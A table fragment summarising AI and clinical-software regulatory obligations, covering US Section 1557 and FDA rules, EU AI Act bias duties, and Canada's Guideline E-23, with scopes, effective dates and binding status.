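| Identify risky tools and reduce discrimination (Section 1557) | Clinical decision tools in federally funded US health programmes | May 1, 2025 | Binding, as issued in 2024 |
| Get clearance or approval where required (FDA) | Clinical software that counts as a medical device | Before sale | Binding, but the advice on testing by group is draft guidance |
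| Check for bias, document and monitor (EU AI Act) | Credit scoring, health and life insurance, emergency triage | December 2, 2027 | Binding from that date |
| The same duties, possibly with some limits | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | Binding from that date |
| Meet six conditions when using sensitive data to find bias (EU, Article 4a) | Any AI system | July 27, 2026 | Optional to use, but the conditions bind |
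| Manage model risk, including AI (Canada, Guideline E-23) | Models at federally regulated banks and insurers | May 1, 2027 | Guideline, applied through supervision |
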